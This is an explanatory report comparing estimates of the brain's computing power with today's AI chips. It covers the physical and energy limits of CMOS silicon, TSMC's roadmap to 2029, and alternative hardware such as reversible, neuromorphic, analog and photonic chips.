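AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a connection between two points in a network. The brain's speed is about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. A small sample of computers had about 590 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio depends on how engineers design computers. Arithmetic has improved faster than memory, so a sample of newer machines could well give a higher figure for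 the same brain.

### A brain's worth of chips

The table converts Carlsmith's range, and the figure he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed, into numbers of H100s. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, costs $26,000 and uses 700 watts. The last column lists the first machine to match each estimate.

| Estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s | Purchase price | Power | First matched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
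| 10^13 (low) | 0.01 | $260 | 7 W | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| 10^15 (middle) | 1 | $26,000 | 700 W | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 10^17 (high) | 100 | $2.6 million | 70 kW | Summit, 2018 |
| 10^21 (unlikely to need more) | 1 million | $26 billion | 700 MW | Colossus 2, by 2026 |

The first three dates come from the standard speed test for supercomputers, which uses 64-bit numbers. The entry for Colossus 2, which is a whole data centre, is based on 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for the brain's signals, so the dates could be somewhat earlier. The costs cover only the chips, running at full speed. At 40% utilisation, each row would need two and a half times as many chips.

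A brain-like computer would also need memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so this would require 1,250 to 12,500 chips, at a cost of about $33 million to $325 million. One H100 can match the middle estimate of the brain's speed, so on that estimate memory would cost over a thousand times as much as arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates don't require a machine to copy the brain's synapses one by one, however, and a machine that did the same tasks with fewer stored numbers would cost less.

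### Running a brain and training one

The table covers only the computing needed to run a trained system, not to train it. For a person, the rough equivalent of training compute is all the computing the brain does while growing up and learning. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

lifetime FLOP = brain FLOP/s × 10^9

On Carlsmith's low, middle and high estimates, this comes to 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform the middle amount in about seven hours. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than the low amount, and training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the high amount.

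If AGI needed only a lifetime's worth of computing, training runs would already be large enough across Carlsmith's whole range, but that range may be too low. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a median of 10^18 FLOP/s from a collection of published estimates. Eighteen years at that speed is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training. The estimates ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so the highest would require ten million times as much computing as the median.

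AI systems may also learn less than people do from the same amount of computing. AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught version of AlphaGo, played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans. At an hour per game, that would take a person almost 300 years. If AGI needed that much experience rather than eighteen years of it, training would take 16 times as much computing. Carey points out that this estimate could be too high, because AlphaGo Zero started with no human knowledge, which future systems could use, or too low, because general intelligence probably takes more examples to learn than Go does.

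The brain also starts life with the results of evolution, and Carey cites a calculation by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that counts evolution as part of the brain's training. They imagined simulating about 10^25 neurons, roughly as many as all animals have at one time, over a billion years. At 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, that comes to 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, far beyond any foreseeable computer. Carey thinks human designers can supply most of what evolution had to discover, with very little computing by comparison. Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick depend heavily on how much designers can supply. The lower evolution figure is more than 17 orders of magnitude above the middle estimate for a lifetime, while Carlsmith's range for running a brain covers only four.

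### Simulating a brain

It would take much more computing to copy how a brain works than to match what it can do. Sandberg and Bostrom studied whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and reproducing it in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. The cost depends on the level of detail:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
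| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion flows in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for individual neurons doesn't match Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, which would give 10^19 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes and small molecules, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation may not be typical of neuroscientists.

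The poll still doesn't contradict Carlsmith's much lower range, because an emulation has to preserve one brain's inner workings, while his estimates cover only the computing needed to do the tasks a brain can do. Similarly, a program that lets a laptop run games for an old console imitates the console's instructions and memory. Simulating the current through every transistor would take far more computing without improving the games.

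Neuroscientists have been running large simulations for two decades. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. The cluster took 50 days to compute one second of activity. It didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them each time it used them. A 2006 simulation on an IBM supercomputer modeled 22 million neurons in more detail, with 11 billion synapses, and ran about 6,000 times slower than real time.

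In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that runs at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and took around 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Running it in real time would take a machine about 32 times as fast, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly 1,800 times as many. If the computing required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human cortex in real time at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

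That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for modelling voltages and ion flows. The match is partly luck, because simulations rarely use a supercomputer's full speed and human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons. It is 20 million times Carlsmith's middle estimate.

More computing power alone would not produce a working copy of a brain. A simulation also needs accurate data on how the neurons connect and how strong each synapse is, and nobody has that data for a whole human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, the field that would have to collect it.

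## How much further can silicon chips improve?

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit FLOP, more than 200 million times the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Chips of this type can't close most of that gap, because reliable logic needs far more than that minimum and the wires between transistors also use energy. According to the most detailed estimate available, they could still become about 200 times as efficient as the H100.

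### Why erasing a bit takes energy

A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into one known state, such as 0, whatever it held before, so the number of possible states halves. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T:

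minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27°C), the minimum heat released by erasing one bit is (1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the result in 1961, and experimenters confirmed it in 2012, according to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. The experimenters used a microscopic glass bead that could sit in either of two positions in a laser trap. The heat came close to the limit only when they erased the bit slowly.

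Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, and when the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it.

A chip that used only kT ln 2 of energy per bit, the Landauer limit, would be useless because random heat would keep flipping its bits. An energy barrier of height E separates a 0 from a 1, and the chance that heat carries the bit over the barrier in one attempt is roughly e^(-E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. A chip with 80 billion transistors running at 1.8 gigahertz has about 10^20 opportunities for such an error every second. Limiting errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, or roughly 90 times the Landauer limit.

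Switching bits quickly takes extra energy. A transistor circuit stores a bit as electric charge and changes it by quickly draining the charge, which turns all the stored energy into heat. Reversible computing would recover some of that energy, but commercial chips don't use it. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

### Adding up the energy in a CMOS chip

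Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology that builds logic from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could ever become. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic, because short numbers take the least energy, and added up two costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

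They assumed that each transistor switch uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. To estimate the number of switches per multiplication, they started from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with 368 transistors, and assumed that a tighter design could use 300. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, so a multiplication takes at least 30 switches. Their upper figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and for transistors that switch more often than usual.

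The H100's transistor count suggests that such overheads are real. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

Each switch must also charge at least one wire. The capacitance of a chip's wires has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and Ho and his colleagues think it could fall tenfold at most. Wires get shorter as transistors move closer together. Gates on a leading chip were about 48 nanometres apart in 2023, and the industry forecast 38 nanometres for 2037. Ho's team took 2.5 nanometres as the physical minimum for gate spacing and assumed that each switch charges a wire five times as long as that.

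The wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, which is now about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. The team's voltage range is 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Leakage is a third way chips can use energy, but Ho and his colleagues left it out because newer transistor designs can make it negligible. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted transistors called FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of a raised channel. At the leakage measured in one such design, a chip with 80 billion transistors would waste about 0.01 watts. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, a figure reported for older designs, the same chip would waste 520 watts.

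The table shows the two ends of each range and the geometric midpoint. The last three rows come from multiplying out the inputs. (The paper prints a different range for the wires, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

| | Most efficient | Midpoint | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 3 × 10^-20 | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 10^-18 |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
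| Wire capacitance (F per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Length of each wire (nm) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Transistor energy per FLOP (J) | 9 × 10^-19 | 5 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| Wire energy per FLOP (J) | 8 × 10^-20 | 6 × 10^-17 | 4 × 10^-14 |
| 4-bit FLOP per joule | 10^18 | 9 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 |

The team then drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The mean is lower than the table's midpoint because a chip is inefficient if either its transistors or its wires use a lot of energy.

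Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about sixteen times as much work, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues interpret this as a 50% chance that progress stops before efficiency improves 200-fold, and they call their model a first pass.

The voltage assumption is the easiest to doubt. Lowering the voltage increases leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling. Suman Datta and his colleagues argued in 2022 that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to control leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. With 0.5 volts in the middle column, the efficiency falls from 9 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15. Low-voltage circuits are also slow. Markov reports that circuits running near or below their switching threshold may use 100 times less energy, but a buyer would need more of them to get the same speed. The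 estimate is also optimistic for a whole chip, because it covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the energy used to fetch data from memory.

### The headroom in 2026

Nvidia says its newest GPU, Rubin, can perform 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 on 4-bit numbers. The more widely advertised 5 × 10^16 applies only to calculations that can skip many zeros. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts Rubin's power rating at 2.3 kilowatts, up from an earlier 1.8.

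At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin performs 1.7 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 170-fold improvement. On 4-bit numbers it performs 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 310-fold improvement. At the lower power rating, the remaining improvement would be about 130-fold for 16-bit numbers and 240-fold for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's figures for a complete 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins work out to 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, close to the figure for the chip alone.

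In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about a fifth more efficient than the H100, which came out four years earlier. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is about 2.7 times as efficient, which amounts to doubling every 2.8 years. Most of the recent gain has therefore been in short number formats, which can't get much shorter.

If efficiency kept doubling every 2.5 years, chips would make the remaining 170-fold improvement and reach their limit around 2045. A limit five times lower would move that date to about 2039, and one five times higher would move it to about 2050. Progress would probably slow well before then, since the last improvements are likely to be the hardest.

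### How large a training run the limit allows

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much computing the world's energy could support. They multiplied 5 × 10^20 joules, roughly all the primary energy the world used in 2021, by the 16-bit limit to get about 10^35 FLOP. A run of exactly 10^35 FLOP would need 3.4 × 10^20 joules, or about 95,000 terawatt-hours, three times the electricity the world generates in a year. With 4-bit numbers throughout, the run would need about 5,900 terawatt-hours, a fifth of a year's generation. On Rubin chips at 16 bits, the run would need over 100 times the world's yearly primary energy.

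The first section's illustrative requirement for AGI was a smaller run of 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the computation that went into Grok 4. On Rubin chips at full efficiency, this run would take about 160 terawatt-hours, or 18 gigawatts for a year. At the CMOS limit, it would take about 1 terawatt-hour, which costs around $95 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The limit also caps how much computation a dollar can buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for about 10^22 16-bit FLOP at the CMOS limit. That number could rise with cheaper electricity but not with cheaper chips.

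### Comparison with the brain

Dividing estimates of the brain's computing speed by its 20 watts gives a number that looks comparable to a chip's efficiency.

| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 |
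| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is about three times as efficient as Rubin at 4 bits, and the CMOS limit is about a hundred times the brain's efficiency. On his high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is over 300 times as efficient as Rubin and about level with the CMOS limit. If the brain does more than that, CMOS chips could never match its efficiency, though they could still match its abilities by using more power.

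The chip and brain figures don't measure exactly the same thing. The chip figures count multiplications and additions at peak speed. The brain figures count the FLOP that Carlsmith thinks would be enough to do the brain's tasks, so they depend on how well he judged which biological details matter. The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Ho and his colleagues note that 4 bits is in line with published estimates of the brain's precision, but Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough. At 8 bits, the CMOS limit is about 1.2 × 10^15, which is 24 times the brain's efficiency on his middle estimate and a quarter of it on his high one.

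The brain's 20 watts power everything it does, including storing memories, sending signals over long distances and keeping its cells alive. The CMOS limit covers only arithmetic and short wires. A complete machine would need extra energy for memory and cooling, so the comparison probably overstates silicon's efficiency relative to the brain's.

### Atoms, heat, delay and cost

Chips could stop improving for other reasons before they reach their energy limit. Markov wrote that by 2014 the insulating layer under a transistor's gate was only a few atoms thick. Current leaked through the layer, and a few missing atoms could change how the transistor behaved. FinFETs avoided the problem because their shape allows a thicker insulator. Whole transistors are still far from atomic size. Transistors in the H100 are about 100 nanometres apart on average, 200 times the width of silicon's repeating crystal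 unit.

Heat is harder to avoid. When transistors shrink faster than their power use falls, a chip can't run all of them at once without overheating. Markov cited a forecast that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay switched off, a condition engineers call dark silicon. Nothing that drastic has happened to AI chips, partly because their makers found ways to supply more power and remove more heat. Rubin's power rating is more than three times the H100's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) described plans to increase the power of each server rack from 120 kilowatts to 600 by 2027.

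Signals also take time to travel. Light in a vacuum covers 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100's clock, and signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower. Markov reports that wires have become slower relative to transistors with each generation, and that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals.

Stacking circuits in three dimensions shortens the distances between them, but the gain is limited. In 1988 David Fisher showed that a calculation with T sequential steps takes at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat grid of processors, however large, and T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. For a trillion-step calculation, stacking lowers the minimum from about 10,000 steps to about 1,000, but only if the number of layers can grow without limit. Markov calls this speedup significant but not dramatic. Delay is less of a problem for training AI models than for many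 other programs, because thousands of chips can work on separate parts of a large matrix calculation.

Chipmakers have overcome supposed limits before. They print circuits with light, and under a standard formula, the smallest features that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can print are about 69 nanometres wide. Chipmakers still used this light for chip generations down to 14 nanometres by distorting the printing patterns to cancel the blur. Cost may be harder to overcome. Markov reported that the cost of designing a chip had doubled in a few years and was becoming prohibitive for chips with small markets. He also reported that Moore's law would last another 10 to 20 years according to the industry's own roadmap, which would end it between 2024 and 2034.

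### The roadmap to 2029

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has published plans up to 2029. Its N2 process entered volume production in late 2025 and uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. The gate controls the current better than a FinFET's three-sided gate, so the transistor can be smaller without leaking as much. N2P is an improved version of N2, and N3P belongs to the earlier FinFET generation. These process names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.

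| Process | Production | Main change | Gain TSMC expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | About the end of 2026 | N2P with power wiring on the back of the chip | Up to 10% faster or 20% less power than N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | Refined N2P | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | Second-generation gate-all-around | 14% faster or 23% less power than N2P |
| A13 | 2029 | Slightly smaller A14 | 6% less area than A14 |
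| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power wiring on the back | 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P |

Moving the power wiring to the back leaves more room on the front for signals, which mainly helps large, power-hungry chips. In April, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reported that A16 had slipped to 2027. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says TSMC now expects to start mass production around the end of 2026, and the first chips should appear about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs.

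The outlook for A14 may have weakened slightly. TSMC (2025) announced power savings of up to 30% compared with N2, whereas the latest figure is 23% compared with N2P. Part of the difference is because N2P is a better process than N2. TSMC confirmed in July that mass production is still planned for 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026).

These steps are small by historical standards. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 cut the energy per switch by 1.4³, or about 2.7-fold, whereas a 23% power saving at the same speed cuts it 1.3-fold. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports that the 2.3-fold gain from N3P to A12 includes improvements to circuit design as well as manufacturing. N3P entered production in late 2024, so the gain takes about five years, or a doubling roughly every four years. To keep up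 the usual pace of a doubling every 2.5 years, chip designers would have to make up the difference, for example by specialising chips further.

TSMC doesn't plan to use high-NA lithography machines for any process through 2029. They focus extreme ultraviolet light through a wider range of angles than current machines, which lets them print features about 40% smaller. Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (2026) attributes the decision to the machines' cost. TSMC's Kevin Zhang has not ruled them out, but he thinks the company can still get enough from its existing machines, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* (2026).

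After A12, TSMC expects to move to a design called CFET, which stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair instead of placing them side by side. *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* (大原, 2026) reports that the company has demonstrated a working CFET memory cell, the smallest so far, and now seems inclined to skip an intermediate design that offered little benefit. A memory cell is much simpler than a processor with billions of transistors, and TSMC has not announced a production date.

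TSMC also plans to start stacking whole A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area between chips as in a stack of N2 chips. Stacking shortens the wires between chips, which saves energy, but heat from the lower chip has to escape through or around the upper one.

### Beyond today's chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that chip technology can improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within today's paradigm, and about six in total if chips approach the Landauer limit. The first figure comes from Ho and his colleagues, and Forethought describes the note as rough.

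The larger figure is based on the Landauer limit, at which a joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result discards 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about three million times the 10^13 Forethought assumes for current chips. That assumption is reasonable, since Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is 7.6 × 10^12.

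Ten erasures per FLOP is much harder to justify, because an ordinary multiplier also discards information at gates inside the circuit. Scaling up the smallest count from Ho and his colleagues gives at least 120 switches for an 8-bit multiplication. If each switch erases a bit and uses 90 times the Landauer limit for reliability, the maximum efficiency falls to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. That is about 4,000 times Rubin's efficiency, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, before counting any energy for wires. Getting much closer to six orders of magnitude would require circuits that avoid discarding information or recover most of the energy they use, which is a step towards reversible computing.

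Forethought also treats a gain in FLOP per joule as an equal gain in effective compute. That is correct only if energy is what limits the amount of computing. Ho and his colleagues found that, at 2023 prices, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, while the chip cost $30,000. An H100 that used no electricity would therefore have made computing only about 9% cheaper.

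## Could other non-biological hardware go further?

Most alternatives to today's digital chips are meant to save energy, but electricity is only a small part of what it costs to own and run an H100. A new kind of chip therefore has to be nearly as cheap and fast as a GPU, or save so much energy that companies can run many more chips from the same power supply. No alternative has yet met either condition for a large AI model.

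### Reversible computing

Instead of draining charge and losing its energy as heat, a reversible chip steers most of the charge back into its power supply and uses it again. To do this it has to raise and lower the voltage gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the heat released when a chip charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V through resistance R:

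sudden charging: ½CV²

gradual charging over time T: (RC/T) × CV²

The second formula holds when T is much longer than RC. If T is 20 times RC, the chip releases a tenth of the usual heat, and doubling T halves that heat.

The saving requires running the chip more slowly. At half the clock speed, each operation takes half the energy and the chip does half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, argues in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) that two slow chips could do the work of one fast chip for half the power. But at 2023 prices for an H100, the second chip would add $30,000 and save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Vaire hopes to recover some of the added cost by packing cooler chips more densely.

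Slowing the circuits down also stops saving energy at some point, because transistors leak current for as long as each operation lasts. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) puts the best speed where leakage accounts for half of the power.

Adiabatic switching works fully only if the logic is reversible too. When a gate erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply, so the gate loses its full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit avoids this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can calculate an answer, copy it, and run the calculation in reverse to clear its workspace. Such a machine can in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, because that limit applies only to erasing.

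Running backwards takes extra memory and steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, studied a machine that saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of its state. With room for S checkpoints, it can complete at most 2^(S-1) steps without erasing anything. At that limit, adding room for one more checkpoint doubles the number of steps but nearly triples the number of operations.

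They proved that the most efficient way to run a long calculation is to do a block of steps reversibly, erase one checkpoint, and repeat. In one example, the machine has room for four checkpoints, and an erasure counts as eight reversible operations. The best block covers four steps and takes nine reversible operations and one erasure, which is equivalent to 17 reversible operations, or 4.25 per step. Erasing a checkpoint after every step would take the equivalent of 9 per step. Working in blocks therefore cuts the total by only about half, even though a reversible operation counts for just an eighth of an erasure.

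Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic chips could be about 100 times as efficient as the best ordinary chips, or 400 times if both run at the same voltage. These preliminary figures leave out the extra memory and steps that adiabatic chips need. They also apply to chips that run on about 0.01 watts, while an H100 draws 70,000 times as much.

*Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) argues that the industry needs this technology because its roadmaps project that the efficiency of ordinary logic gates will only double over the next dozen years. Frank now works for Vaire, so he has an interest in the argument. The roadmaps may also be too pessimistic, since TSMC expects a 2.3-fold gain in about five years, partly from better circuit design.

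In May 2025 Vaire announced that its test chip, Ice River, could recycle 50% of its energy. According to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that figure came from simulations. BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) reported that it covered only the resonator, the circuit that supplies the gradual voltage changes, and left out significant overheads.

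When Vaire tested the physical chip that August, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* similarly reports that a conventional adder would use 1.41 times as much energy as Vaire's, so Vaire's saves 29%. These are the company's own measurements. The chip contains only simple circuits such as adders, and its 22-nanometre manufacturing process dates from about 2012. It handles data at 500 megahertz, less than a third of an H100's clock speed.

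Vaire aims to build an AI chip almost 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary silicon, according to eeNews Europe, and hopes to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* reported that Vaire still had to produce more demonstration chips.

Thornton describes other drawbacks. Most adiabatic designs send every signal along two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge every wire in every cycle, while an ordinary chip uses switching energy only when a value changes. If a tenth of the wires change in a typical cycle, an adiabatic chip has to cut the loss per charge about tenfold to match an ordinary chip's energy use. Thornton expects the technology to suit repetitive arithmetic rather than general-purpose processors. The matrix multiplication in AI models is repetitive, so AI is one of the better uses for adiabatic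 chips.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips borrow two features of the brain. They store data next to the circuits that use it, which avoids fetching it from distant memory, and each circuit computes only when it receives a spike from another circuit. If few circuits are active at once, the chip can skip most of the computation.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2. Each weight in the model's main layers is -1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale, so the chip can add an input, subtract it or skip it instead of multiplying. They compared Loihi 2 with an H100 running the same model and with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt chip for small devices, running a different model, Qwen.

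| Energy per token (millijoules) | Writing text | Reading a 500-token prompt | Reading a 16,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, with Qwen | 785–1,200 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| H100 | about 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

In most of these cases, Loihi 2 uses about half as much energy as the Jetson or less. It also seems to use 25 times less energy than the H100 when writing text, but the H100 was serving one user and producing only 13 tokens a second. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that rate requires about 10^10 FLOP/s, a hundred-thousandth of the chip's peak speed. Data centres serve many users at once to keep their chips busy. When the H100 had enough work, from processing a long prompt, it used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy. The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates from a preliminary implementation.

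The energy savings over the Jetson come with lower accuracy. The model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 41.1% for a conventional language model of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen, which is somewhat larger and better trained. Random guessing would score about 33%. Most of the loss comes from the choice of model, since converting it to Loihi 2's number format barely changed the score.

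*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger saving for language models on Loihi 2, up to tenfold, but that comparison is also with small GPUs. Size is another obstacle. Abreu and colleagues used a 32-chip system, and GPT-3 would need about 15,000 chips at the same ratio of chips to parameters. Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 system Intel has announced, has 1,152.

### Analog chips that compute in memory

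A digital chip fetches a model's weights from memory before multiplying by them. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and does the multiplication in that device. When the chip applies a voltage to the device, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 devices can do a million multiplications and sum the results in one step.

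In 2023 IBM researchers reported in *Nature* that they had run a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five such chips. The analog version got 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the original software. At best, a chip did about 1.2 × 10^13 operations per joule, between Nvidia's 8-bit and 4-bit figures for Rubin. But that figure doesn't include the energy used by the conventional computer that did the rest of the model's calculations.

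Accuracy is hard to keep because the conductances drift and the currents are noisy. The chip must also convert currents back into digital numbers, and more precise converters use more energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) finds that analog multiplication needs devices designed for the purpose, because a good digital transistor only has to be clearly on or off.

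Larger claims are based on simulations. In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* that an analog design could reduce the energy used for attention by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with a GPU. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The saving for a whole model would be much smaller. For example, if attention used half of a model's energy, eliminating that energy use would only halve the total.

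Scale is a problem here too. IBM's chips held about 9 million weights each, so GPT-3 would need more than 19,000 of them. Training a model is harder than running a finished one because it changes the weights constantly, and many analog memory devices are slow to rewrite, imprecise and prone to wear.

### Photonic chips

Photonic chips do arithmetic with light. They encode inputs in the brightness of light beams, send the beams through components that dim each one according to a weight, and measure the combined light. Moving data with light doesn't require charging a wire along the path, so sending data farther takes little extra energy.

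Most of the energy goes into converting electronic signals to light and back. Multiplying a list of 100 numbers by a 100-by-100 matrix takes 10,000 multiplications but only 200 conversions, so larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication. They also lose more light and need more precise detectors. A 100-by-100 grid holds only 10,000 weights, and the chip would have to reload it 17.5 million times to use all of GPT-3's weights once.

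The US company Lightmatter described one of the most complete photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor combines six chips in one package and runs image-recognition models, language models and programs that play Atari games. It performs 6.55 × 10^13 operations per second on about 80 watts, using a 16-bit number format. That is about 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, less than 60% of the H100's efficiency. In September 2025 Microsoft researchers projected that a larger version of their computer, which combines light with analog electronics, could be over 100 times as efficient as a leading GPU, but their prototype was far too small to test this.

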